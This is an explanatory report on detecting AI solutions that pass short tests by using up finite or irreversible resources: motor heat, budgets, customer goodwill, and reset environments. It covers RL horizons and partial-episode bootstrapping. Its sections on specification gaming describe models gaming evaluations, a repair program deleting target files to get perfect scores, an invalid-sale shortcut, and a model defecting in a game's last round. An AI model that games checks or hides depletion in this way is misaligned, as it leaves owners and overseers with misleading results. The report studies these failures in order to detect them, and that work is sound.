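# Detecting AI solutions that pass tests by using up finite or irreversible resources

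## What it means to pass a test by using something up

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulated runs of 20 seconds each. With the ordinary version of the controller, the real robot walked with 3 kg on its back for about seven minutes, the length of some twenty training runs, before a knee motor overheated and the robot stopped.

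The same thing can happen wherever people judge an AI system by a short test. The system reaches the required score by using up something the score doesn't measure, such as the working life of a machine, a budget, or customers' patience. The result is genuine, but the owner learns little from it about how long the performance will last or what condition things will be in afterwards.

Here, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, in software or in the physical world, to reach a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but the agent often learns one through reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial-and-error training to maximize total numerical reward. An episode is one run of a task from a starting state to a stop, after which the environment usually resets. The horizon is the length of time, or the number of steps,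 over which performance counts. The walking robot's training episodes lasted 20 seconds, but someone who bought it to carry parcels would care about a horizon of hours, and probably years.

### Stocks, depletion and durability

A resource stock is a quantity that actions draw down and that recovers slowly or not at all. Depletion means drawing it down faster than it recovers. For example, if a tank holds 1,000 litres of water and refills at 10 litres an hour, a pump that draws 60 litres an hour removes a net 50 litres an hour and empties the tank in 20 hours. The pump would supply water without interruption throughout a one-hour or a ten-hour test. If the testers score flow, a pump that draws 8 litres an hour would score worse in both tests, even though it could run indefinitely. For the robot's motor, the stock is its thermal margin, the gap between its current temperature and its shutdown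 temperature.

A motor cools again if it rests, but other losses are permanent, or nearly so. A change is irreversible if the agent or its users cannot undo it with the means they have. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the actions of AI agents that operate software tools, and they define reversibility relative to the party who would have to do the recovering. Deleting a file is reversible for someone who has a backup and permission to restore it, and irreversible for a colleague who has neither. On their account, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has already seen the change or acted on it. Compensation falls short of restoration because it leaves a limited difference, which the responsible party accepts. For example, a refund may compensate a customer for a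 week's wait without undoing the delay.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work already under way, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would take too many resources. By that standard, a program that would take two years to untangle has changed irreversibly, even though a programmer could in principle rewrite every line.

A durable solution is one that keeps working at the required level over its intended period of use. This is an old idea in engineering. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines durability relative to stated conditions of use and maintenance and a stated end point, with explicit units such as calendar time, operating cycles or distance run. Calling a solution "durable" therefore means little without a number. A gait that lasts seven minutes is durable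 enough for a film shoot. Maintenance matters too: if the plan includes new brake pads every year, worn brake pads don't count against the car's durability.

The last basic term is end-state value, which is how much the situation left at the end of a test is worth for continued use. Two agents can earn the same score and leave very different situations behind. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) formalizes this idea. In addition to the reward for the current task, the agent receives a reward for how well it could still carry out future tasks from the state it has reached, weighted by how much the future matters relative to the present. The proposal treats every possible state as an equally likely future goal. Real owners have narrower wishes, but the assumption means the designer doesn't have to list them.

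### What can run down

The stocks that matter in practice fall into five rough kinds.

- Hardware life. A driver who holds a car on a hill with the clutch gets a smooth start every time, until the clutch wears through.
- Money, and other budgets such as fuel, computing time or a quota of requests. A household with savings can live beyond its income for a year and look prosperous throughout.
- People's goodwill. A shop assistant who presses an extended warranty on every customer will have a good month.
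- Shared stocks that renew themselves, such as fish, groundwater or pasture. A crew that lands twice what the fishery replaces has excellent seasons for a while, and other crews bear part of the cost.
- The ease of later change. An office that adds another extension lead whenever somebody needs a socket ends up with power everywhere and a tangle that nobody dares to unplug. Software accumulates the same kind of tangle.

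These resources differ a good deal in how easy they are to monitor. A bank balance can be read directly, but goodwill has to be inferred. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates this difficulty by having an agent run a software company for 500 days without seeing how satisfied its customers are. The agent has to judge their satisfaction from cancellations, support records and complaints on social media. There is no agreed unit for measuring how easy later changes will be. When a resource is shared, other people draw on it too, so a falling level does not show that the agent caused the fall. To establish that, an evaluator needs a baseline, which is a state or course of events to compare against, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

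Some solutions use up nothing but still stop working, because they depend on a condition that happens to hold during the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could do well by eating every other item without looking at it. Shuffling the order removed the loophole. Comparing the world before and after the test would not have revealed this dependence, because the networks had used nothing up, so testers have to change the condition to expose it.

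### How a test misses the cost

The simplest case is a test that ends too early. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for another four-legged robot. An extra 10 watts of heating in one motor raises its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, and by roughly twenty degrees if the robot keeps walking until the temperature settles. A twenty-degree rise can be enough to stop a robot, but a 20-second test would show only the first half a degree, which is easy to overlook.

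A test can also undo what the agent used up by resetting the environment between runs. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical RL set-ups restore the starting state every 100 to 1,000 steps, or between a few seconds and a few minutes of operation. They write that the episodic setting "hides the costs of assuming oracle resets". An oracle reset always returns the environment to its starting state and requires nothing of the agent. A robot that practises closing a door needs someone to open it again. A robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach is no longer useful in a real workshop, but in the laboratory the object is back in place for the next episode. Without resets, the damage from one run would lower the agent's own later scores, so the agent would have a reason to avoid it.

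Sharma and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of evaluation. The first measures how well a trained policy performs from a fresh start, such as how well a cleaning robot cleans a messy home. The second averages the reward over the agent's whole working life, with no return to the beginning, so it measures how clean the robot keeps the home. When the researchers made resets rarer, algorithms designed for episodes performed poorly.

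Finally, a long, continuous test may still not measure the stock. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why this omission is so common. They split the reward an agent ought to receive into a part for the task and a part for the environment. Designers usually get the task part roughly right, because they are thinking about the task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, including what ought to stay as it is, and nobody can write all of that down. CEO-Bench is a long test with this omission. Its score is the cash on hand at the end of day 500, so customers and reputation affect it only through the cash they bring in before then. An agent that stopped paying for customer support in the last week, and lost every customer the week after, could therefore score higher than one that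 left a healthy company.

All of these gaps were present in the walking robot's case. Its episodes were short, each began from a fresh starting state, and the ordinary controller's reward had no term for heat. Closing only one gap may not help much. Qian and colleagues added a heat term for their improved controller, but temperatures change so little within 20 seconds that they also had to start many training runs with the motors already near their limit to expose the controller to the problem.

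### Justified spending, lost threads and intent

Nearly every useful action uses something up, as a rocket burns fuel to fly, so a test that flagged all consumption would be worthless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes necessary changes from unnecessary ones using two examples. An agent that crosses a room by the shortest path knocks over a vase, which it could have avoided by taking a little longer. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that the task did not call for. An agent that makes an omelette, however, has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on all irreversible change would also stop the agent from making the omelette.

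Besides whether the task required using up the resource, it matters whether the people affected knew about the depletion and accepted it. A programmer who takes a shortcut to meet a launch date is justified if they tell the team and schedule the repair, but if they tell no one, the shortcut is hidden depletion. The code may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the owner wanted and was told. When the owner's wishes are vague, the distinction will be vague too. A rescue robot that ruins its motors carrying someone out of a fire has also depleted a resource, but hardly anyone would object.

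Performance can also decline over a long task because the agent forgets its plan, contradicts earlier decisions or stops paying attention, even though a competent agent would have had ample resources from the same start. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested failed to sustain a coherent strategy, and many went bankrupt. Even in their best runs, only three models finished with more than the starting balance of $1 million. On a graph, this kind of failure looks like a solution wearing out, because in both cases performance starts well and then declines.

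*Revisable by Design* draws a distinction that helps tell a confused agent from one that has used something up. It separates an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from its world state (the changes it has made outside itself). Anyone running the agent can roll back the epistemic state by cutting its context short, but can roll back only part of the world state. This suggests that a rough check is to give a fresh copy of the agent the situation at the point of decline. If the fresh copy recovers, the old one was confused. If it fails there but does well from the original starting point, something in the world has probably run down. The two problems often occur together, since a confused agent also wastes money. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three models that finished CEO-Bench with a gain, built up a large customer base, grew more passive once it had a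 cash reserve, and dropped to zero customers partway through. Nobody could tell from the final balance alone whether it had worn its customers out or stopped looking after them.

Depletion does not require intent either. In the early 1990s, as Lehman and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground, scoring each by its average velocity during a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. Each creature's starting height gave it a single store of energy, which it used up in the fall. Sims fixed the test by letting the creatures settle before scoring began. Evolution has no foresight or intent, so the falling came entirely from selection on a ten-second score. For the same reason, an evaluator may find no signs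 of bad faith in an AI agent's written reasoning even when its solution depletes a resource.

Sims's creatures also did not interfere with the measurement, which correctly recorded that they moved fast. In another case from the same collection, a program did tamper with the measurement. An automatic program-repair system scored candidate programs by comparing their output with target files, and one candidate deleted those files. From then on, it and all its peers received perfect scores.

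### Relation to specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. Their standard example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over instead. They blame the task description, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly, and they treat reward tampering as a separate problem.

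Most hidden depletion is specification gaming in this sense. The owner wanted a robot that walks all afternoon, but the specification covered only 20 seconds. Since a task specification here includes the training environment as well as the reward formula, an episode that is too short is a misspecification even if every term in the reward is right. But specification gaming doesn't always involve depletion, since the robot arm can flip bricks all day and use up nothing beyond ordinary wear. Depletion is also harder to spot. Anyone watching the arm sees at once that the brick is upside down, but a robot that can walk for only seven minutes looks the same for the first six as one that can walk all afternoon.

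Gaming is common among recent AI models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly under the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings where gaming was possible, and every frontier model they tested gamed the evaluation at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after RL training for step-by-step reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

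That is good evidence that models trained by RL will take a shortcut when the score allows one. It doesn't show how often they deplete resources, because none of the eight settings tracks how much of a resource is left. The closest is a sales task in which the agent can meet its quarterly quota by recording an invalid sale, such as one with too deep a discount. Somebody would have to reverse that sale in the next quarter, after the test has ended.

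## Why short episodes favour depletion

In reinforcement learning, whoever sets up the training decides how far into the future to add up rewards, and rewards after that point don't count.

### Two ways of adding up reward

Researchers call the sum the return. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out two versions of it. Over a fixed horizon of T steps, the return is

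G(T) = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r(T)

where r(1) is the reward for the first step, r(2) the reward for the second, and r(T) the reward for the last step that counts. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward a little more for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third. If γ is 1, every reward up to step T counts in full.

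The other version has no last step:

G(∞) = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …

Here γ has to be below 1, because otherwise any steady income would add up to infinity and a large income could not be compared with a small one. An income of r per step forever is then worth r/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to the sum, and researchers often call it the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.

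### A policy that dies at step 20 and leads until step 33

Suppose policy A earns 10 a step by drawing on a stock that lasts 20 steps, and earns nothing after that. Policy B earns 6 a step indefinitely. Without discounting, their totals depend on when the test ends:

| Test ends at step | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 20 | 200 | 120 |
| 33 | 200 | 198 |
| 34 | 200 | 204 |
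| 100 | 200 | 600 |

A tester who stops at step 20 sees no sign of a problem. By step 30, A has earned nothing for ten steps but still ranks first by total score. Running the test past the failure is therefore not enough if the score is a total. In this case, the problem is easy to detect by checking the reward per step at the end of the run.

The more A earns per step from depletion, the longer B takes to overtake it. If A earns a per step for n steps and B earns b per step, B takes the lead after n·a/b steps. If A had earned 50 per step, it would have stayed ahead until step 166.

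Even over an infinite horizon, discounting can favour depletion. A's return is 10(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ) and B's is 6/(1 − γ), so A's return is higher when γ²⁰ is less than 0.4, or γ is below about 0.955. At γ = 0.9, A returns 88 and B returns 60. At γ = 0.99, A returns 182 and B returns 600.

The common discount factor of 0.99 looks safe here only because the stock is so small. With the same two incomes and γ = 0.99, A has the higher discounted return if its stock lasts 92 steps or more. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 92 steps in under two seconds, whereas a motor can take minutes to overheat. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) reports this problem in an agent that schedules ultrasound heart scans. Each step lasted one minute, and an episode had several hundred steps. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon was well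 under two hours, so penalties at the end of the episode had little influence on earlier decisions.

### What an agent does when it can see the clock

In the standard benchmarks of 2018, episodes stopped after a set number of steps, and the agent usually had no information about how many were left. Pardo and colleagues argued that withholding this information was a mistake if the time limit was part of the task. They illustrated the point with a tiny puzzle called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts each T-step episode in a safe place, where it can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. The jump lands it in a trap with no exit, where every further step gives a reward of −1.

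An agent that knows how much time remains can wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, for a total of 1. Without that information, it can't time the jump, so its best policy is to stay put and collect 0. The jumper is the better agent under the puzzle's rules. But if the episode ran for another 100 steps, the jumper's total would fall to −99, while the agent that stayed put would still have 0.

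The same behaviour appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it in 300-step episodes with the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before the limit to gain some extra distance. They called this a "photo finish" and noted that the robot would fall if the simulation continued. The version they trained without the time input did not learn to dive.

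Test designers sometimes hide or randomize the end date, which can remove the dive. This has no effect on a policy like A, which overdraws from the first step regardless of what the agent knows about the ending. Hiding the time is also difficult. Pardo and colleagues point out that other observations, such as the distance covered so far, can reveal it.

### Counting the value of the last state

Often the time limit is not part of the task. Trainers end episodes early because restarting exposes the agent to more varied situations, but they want a policy that keeps working past the limit. Pardo and colleagues proposed a small change to the learning rule for these cases.

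Many RL algorithms keep an estimate, v(s), of the future return from each state s. After every step the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target, which is normally the reward just received, r, plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is bootstrapping. The two rules differ in the target they use when the clock stops the run:

| What happens after the step | Target if the time limit is part of the task | Target if the time limit is only a training convenience |
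|---|---|---|
| The run continues | r + γ·v(s′, n), where n is the number of steps left | r + γ·v(s′) |
| The environment ends the run, for instance because the robot falls | r | r |
| The clock ends the run | r | r + γ·v(s′) |

In the middle column, the state at the time limit has no value, whatever its condition. In the right-hand column, the agent gets credit for what it could still earn from that state, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping.

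Suppose A and B run for only five steps, with γ = 0.99. On rewards alone, A beats B by 49 to 29. But A then has 15 steps of stock left, worth about 140, while B's position is still worth 600. Adding the discounted values of these final states to the rewards gives 182 for A and 600 for B, the same as over the infinite horizon. A five-step test can therefore rank the two policies correctly, provided the estimate of the last state's value is right.

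The agent can learn such estimates even when no single run is long enough to show them. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move reduced the total reward by 1, and each run lasted three steps. Suppose a run ends one move short of the larger reward. Other runs have started from that cell and reached the corner, so the agent already has a good estimate of the cell's value and can use it to update its estimates for earlier cells on the path. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned always to head for the 50, even from cells where three steps were too few to reach it.

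A Hopper agent trained with the new rule on 200-step episodes went on to hop for at least a million steps, which is about two hours of simulated time and 5,000 times the length of a training episode. The ordinary algorithm, which treated the time limit as a real ending, did much worse when it had to continue past that limit. This is good evidence that short episodes need not produce short-lived behaviour. It is weaker evidence about depletion, because the simulated hopper's motors don't overheat and its joints don't wear out. It only has to keep its balance, and it has many chances to lose it within a 200-step episode.

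A stock that runs down more slowly is harder to handle. Suppose every five-step run of policy A starts with the stock full. The agent then always has at least 16 steps' worth left when it acts, and every step it experiences has earned a reward of 10. A value estimate that fits this experience could settle at 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000, against 600 for B. Bootstrapping would then favour A, the depleting policy, just as the short test did. The same error can arise if the agent's inputs don't include the level of the stock. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reliable predictions and that trainers may have to vary the starting states to get them, much as Qian and colleagues did with hot motors.

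Later work on judging robot policies from recorded runs found a related weakness. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses bootstrapping so that a run that timed out doesn't automatically count as a failure. Among the methods compared, this one consistently did best on the measure for successes and worst on the measure for failures, and the paper attributes both results to the bootstrapping. Treating unfinished runs leniently helps when a slow robot would eventually have succeeded, but it is a drawback when the evaluator is looking for robots that are about to fail.

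Another option is to keep the run going and measure what happens. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much longer to run. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the discounted reward left uncounted after m extra steps is at most r_max·γᵐ/(1 − γ). With rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.99, about 690 extra steps bring that remainder below 1. In the paper's experiments on simulated robots, the extension reduced the total number of steps needed for training by 10.4%, even with the extra steps counted. However, the guarantee covers only discounted reward. A collapse 2,000 steps later would make almost no difference to the sum, and a run extended according to the formula could end before the collapse happened.

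*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction between a real ending and a timeout as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

### Resets refill the stock

Running more episodes doesn't lengthen the horizon. Suppose a tester runs policies A and B for 50 episodes of 20 steps each, and the environment refills the stock before each episode. A earns 10,000 in total and B earns 6,000. Over the same 1,000 steps without resets, A earns 200 and B still earns 6,000. The 50 episodes measure very precisely how A performs when it starts with a full stock, but that is of little use to an owner who has to pay for the refills.

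A programming error can also make the learning rule treat a reset as the result of the agent's action. Training software often stores runs end to end in one long list, so the entry after a timeout is the start of the next run. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for RL, therefore requires a separate value for the state where the run stopped. Software that used the next run's first entry instead would credit the agent's last action with the refill, so an agent that had just emptied its stock would appear to have restored it.

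*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model as a courier in a simulated city, where it chooses orders and travels on foot or by scooter. Its time, stamina, battery charge and money carry over from one delivery to the next throughout a shift of up to 60 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 92% of deliveries when it had a single order. Over a whole shift, it earned $18.30, or 76% of the $24 earned by a search program with access to copies of the simulation. The smaller Qwen3.6 completed 87% of single-order deliveries and earned 56% as much as the search program over a whole shift.

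Much of that gap comes from poor choices between orders rather than depletion, as when a courier accepts a distant, well-paid delivery and has no time left for two nearby ones that would have paid more together. A single-order test misses both kinds of loss because it doesn't measure the effect on later orders. Kang and colleagues also trained a small model on complete shifts, which raised its income in unfamiliar cities by 54.3%. Adding penalties for running red lights and hitting obstacles raised income by 14% compared with training on earnings alone, even though the income figure excludes those penalties. Kang and colleagues suggest that a courier who avoids disruptions keeps more time and resources for later orders. Even a full-shift test can miss depletion near the end of the shift, because the earnings formula has no term for the charge left in the scooter, so finishing with a flat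 battery doesn't reduce earnings.

### Training language-model agents against a step limit

Most agents in use today run on language models, and their trainers usually handle time limits more crudely than robotics researchers do. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. The agent works through a task by calling tools, and the run stops if it reaches a limit of K steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. What it leaves behind affects the reward only as far as the success check covers it. An agent that used up a month's computing budget to finish the task would receive the same reward as one that spent almost nothing.

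The step limit shapes what the agents learn. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps, then tested them with a limit of 30. The agent trained with five steps often stopped early with plenty of steps left. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, make the same argument about models that reason at length before answering. They write the training and test goals as separate formulas with separate length limits, and conclude that optimizing the first does not also optimize the second. Only runs that finish within the training limit can earn a reward, so training implicitly penalizes longer runs and encourages the model to stop near that limit.

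Neither experiment tracks a resource that the agent can use up. Both support the premise of the depletion argument, that an agent learns the time horizon of its training and keeps it in deployment, but they don't show that the agent will deplete resources.

Lengthening training episodes to discourage depletion takes more compute and can make the agent worse. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the base model in Shen and colleagues' experiments succeeded 55.8% of the time. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps per episode raised this to 59.1%, but a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%. Long episodes make it hard to work out which actions contributed to the result, and the agent drifted into aimless clicking. Starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training worked best, at 64.8%.

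Zhang and colleagues adjust the limit automatically. They take the length that 90% of recent successful runs stay within, add a little headroom, and gradually move the limit towards that number. They found that beyond a certain limit, success rates level off while computation keeps rising, so their method saves up to 25% of the text processed per training step in one benchmark. This suits their purpose, but it is close to the worst possible rule for detecting depletion, because it sets the horizon by how long the agent takes to succeed, and damage that shows up after success can never lengthen it.

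Trainers of reasoning models must also decide how to treat an answer that hits the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a large-scale training system, notes that the default is to penalize such answers, which can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Leaving the unfinished answers out of the training update made training more stable. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that excluding them helps at a limit of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but that by 32,000 tokens training goes better when they are included. Discarding the run avoids a false penalty, but it supplies no information about what would have come next, which partial-episode bootstrapping tries to estimate.

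In conversation, an episode can be as short as one reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that models trained on the reward for their next turn tend to optimize it at the expense of the whole conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) uses a method roughly similar to valuing the last state. It simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply for where it leads. Longer episodes do not solve every problem. In the 2026 paper, a model trained over as many as four replies, with a second model playing the user, exploited the same weaknesses in the scoring as before.

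### When the end is real

However, exhausting the stock is the right thing to do if the task really does end and everyone knows when. A disposable medical sensor that has to work for 14 days should have a nearly empty battery on day 15. If the battery is still half full, the patient has been wearing a heavier device than necessary.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a game in which a group shares a renewable resource for 20 rounds. The stock grows back completely if the group harvests half of it each round, but never grows back if they harvest all of it. With a stock of 100 tonnes, harvesting half every round yields 1,000 tonnes over the game. The best possible plan is to harvest half for 19 rounds and everything in the last, which yields 1,050 tonnes. The same logic applies to the 120-round fishery in *Theory of Scene*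 (2026).

Compared with permanent restraint, stripping the resource in the final round adds only 5%, and stripping it one round early adds nothing. If the group strips it in round 20 and the game turns out to last 40 rounds, they finish with 1,050 tonnes instead of the 2,000 that restraint would have brought. Exhausting the stock at the end is optimal, but it is justified only if the group is fairly confident about the end date. That date must also be the end for everyone with a claim on the stock. A fisherman who retires next month does have a short horizon, but his neighbours may mean to fish for another thirty years.

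Some language models change their behaviour when they know an episode is about to end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated games in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither does. The other player's goodwill is a resource in these games, worth preserving only while there are rounds left to use it. The prompt stated that there would be ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth and never in the tenth, so its earlier behaviour would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the last round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, possibly because it valued cooperation for its own sake, although Affonso can't rule out that it didn't reason backwards from the end.

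Ordinary planning software behaves the same way, without any learning. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019), a text on running power systems, observes that an optimal plan for a battery leaves it empty at the end of the planning period unless the operator adds a further condition, since any leftover charge could have replaced some of the power the operator paid for. The plan is correct if nothing after that period matters. Operators will need charge later, so they require the battery to finish at a set level, such as half full or where it started, or they put a price on the final charge. *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) imposes such a condition on a small local grid.

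The problem is therefore a mismatch between the length of the test and how long the policy will be used. A test can be too long as well as too short. If someone needs a policy for 15 steps, A is the better choice, and a 100-step test would wrongly reject it. If nobody knows how long the policy will be used, the discount factor γ can be read as the probability that use continues for another step. A and B are then equally good when the chance of stopping at each step is about 4.5%, which gives an expected life of about 22 steps. Setting γ to 0.9 for a machine that will run for years trains the agent as if the machine were expected to last only about ten steps.

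Energy planners have a practical way to check whether a planning horizon is long enough. *How long is long enough?* (2024) solves the same storage problem twice, forcing the battery to finish at its lowest reachable level in one run and its highest in the other. The operator will carry out only the opening stretch of the plan before planning again, so the horizon is long enough for that decision if both solutions give the same battery level at the end of that stretch. If the levels differ, the assumed final level is still affecting the decision. The method needs a model of the battery and a known range of final levels, and evaluators rarely have the equivalent for customers' patience or a tangled codebase.

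## Motors, heat and worn tools

Engineers have workable models for two finite resources, a motor's thermal margin and a tool's remaining strength. A motor regains its margin when it rests, but a tool that has started to crack under repeated loads does not recover.

### How a motor warms up

Current heats a motor's windings, and the motor loses heat faster the hotter it is relative to the air around it. Qian and colleagues start from the standard equation for a single motor:

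C · dT/dt = I²·R_w − (T − T_air)/R_th

T is the motor's temperature, T_air the temperature of the air, I the current and R_w the electrical resistance of the windings. C is the heat capacity, the energy it takes to warm the motor by one degree, and R_th is the thermal resistance, which is high if heat escapes slowly. At a constant current, the temperature climbs quickly at first and then levels off at a steady state, where heat escapes as fast as the current produces it:

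T(t) = T_air + (T_steady − T_air)·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The time constant τ equals R_th·C. It is the time the motor takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its steady state.

The numbers in this example are invented but roughly match how a loaded walking robot behaves. The air is at 20 °C, the motor would eventually settle at 80 °C, the robot shuts down when the motor reaches 60 °C, and τ is 380 seconds. Starting at air temperature, the motor reaches 60 °C after 380 × ln 3 ≈ 417 seconds, or just under seven minutes. In the first 20 seconds it warms by about 3 °C.

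Torque is roughly proportional to current, so heating grows with the square of the torque. A gait that needs 20% less torque produces 36% less heat, so the same motor would settle at about 58 °C, just under the limit.

| Walking time | Ordinary gait | Gait with 20% less torque |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 23 °C | 22 °C |
| 2 minutes | 36 °C | 30 °C |
| 5 minutes | 53 °C | 41 °C |
| 7 minutes | 60 °C, shutdown | 46 °C |
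| 20 minutes | – | 57 °C |

After 20 seconds, the motor temperatures for a gait that is about to fail and one that could continue until the battery runs out differ by one degree. With the current off, this motor cools from 60 °C to 30 °C in about nine minutes, so a rest between short tests resets its temperature.

A four-legged robot usually has twelve such motors packed close together, and they warm each other. Qian and colleagues therefore link the twelve equations into a network, with extra nodes for the onboard computer and the surroundings. The robot stops when any motor passes its temperature limit. Ségas and colleagues point out that a gait can be efficient overall and still overload one joint, so overheating is a different problem from wasting energy.

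### Putting heat into the reward

The robot that stopped after seven minutes was a Unitree A1, a small commercial quadruped, walking at 1 m/s. Qian and colleagues gave their improved controller the motor temperatures as inputs and penalized it whenever a motor broke this rule:

dT/dt ≤ γ·(T_max − T)

T_max is the limit, 60 °C, and γ is a constant that sets how strict the rule is (not the discount factor). The rule lets a motor well below the limit warm quickly, allows no warming at the limit, and requires a motor above it to cool. In the example above, with γ at 0.02 per second, the ordinary gait would start to incur the penalty at about 57 °C. To keep the penalty focused on motors near the limit, the formula treats any temperature below 55 °C as 55 °C and any above 65 °C as 65 °C.

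The rule concerns the rate of warming because that rate changes as soon as the robot changes its torque, while the temperature barely moves within an episode. For the hot starts in training, Qian and colleagues drew motor temperatures at random from a range that went up to 10 °C above the limit. The lower end of the range is 25 °C below the limit in their table of settings but 35 °C below in their text. The table is probably right, since a follow-up by an overlapping team uses the table's range. Qian and colleagues also added random loads of up to 4 kg and steady pushes on the body, because a robot rarely overheats without extra load.

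The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the length of its training episodes, which it describes as 100 time steps, or 20 seconds. The controller acts 50 times a second, so 100 steps would take two seconds, and 20 seconds would take 1,000 steps. Twenty seconds is more likely, since it is a common length for training simulated walkers. The argument holds either way, because the motor in the example warms by only 0.3 °C in two seconds.

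With the heat-aware controller, the real robot walked until its battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. Qian and colleagues report a duration of over 27 minutes in their abstract and more than 26 in their results. Because of outdoor conditions, they could not start both controllers at the same motor temperature. This weakens the comparison a little, but a warm start could hardly explain a fourfold difference.

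The gain came from posture. In simulation, the heat-aware robot held its body higher and took quicker steps, so its joints needed less torque to support the same weight, much as standing tires a person less than squatting. But the robot kept this posture even when its motors were cool, which Qian and colleagues say makes it less agile on steep slopes and stairs. The ordinary controller may well be better for a robot that has to cross a rough site once, in three minutes.

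Qian and colleagues took their heat penalty from *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which describes a walking robot version of Disney's animated snowman. The robot's heavy head sits on small motors inside a slim, costumed neck. In one test, the robot looked upwards while turning its head from side to side. Without the penalty, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and Müller's team stopped the run to protect it. With the penalty, the robot performed the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the final minute, below its limit of 80 °C. As the motor neared the limit, the robot let its head drift towards the horizontal. This took extra torque at first but less afterwards, so measuring only those first seconds would have made the correction look like added strain.

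Müller and colleagues' fitted model of the neck motor implies a time constant of about 26 seconds, if their cooling coefficient is per second. A 20-second test would then cover more than half of this motor's temperature rise, compared with 5% in the walking example. Parts of the same robot can have very different time constants, so they can need heat tests of different lengths.

### Starting a test near the limit

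Starting with a hot motor is useful for testing as well as training. In the one-motor equation, a motor at its temperature limit keeps warming only if its steady-state temperature is above that limit. In the example, the ordinary gait takes nearly seven minutes to overheat from cold but 36 seconds from 58 °C, while the gentler gait never overheats from either temperature.

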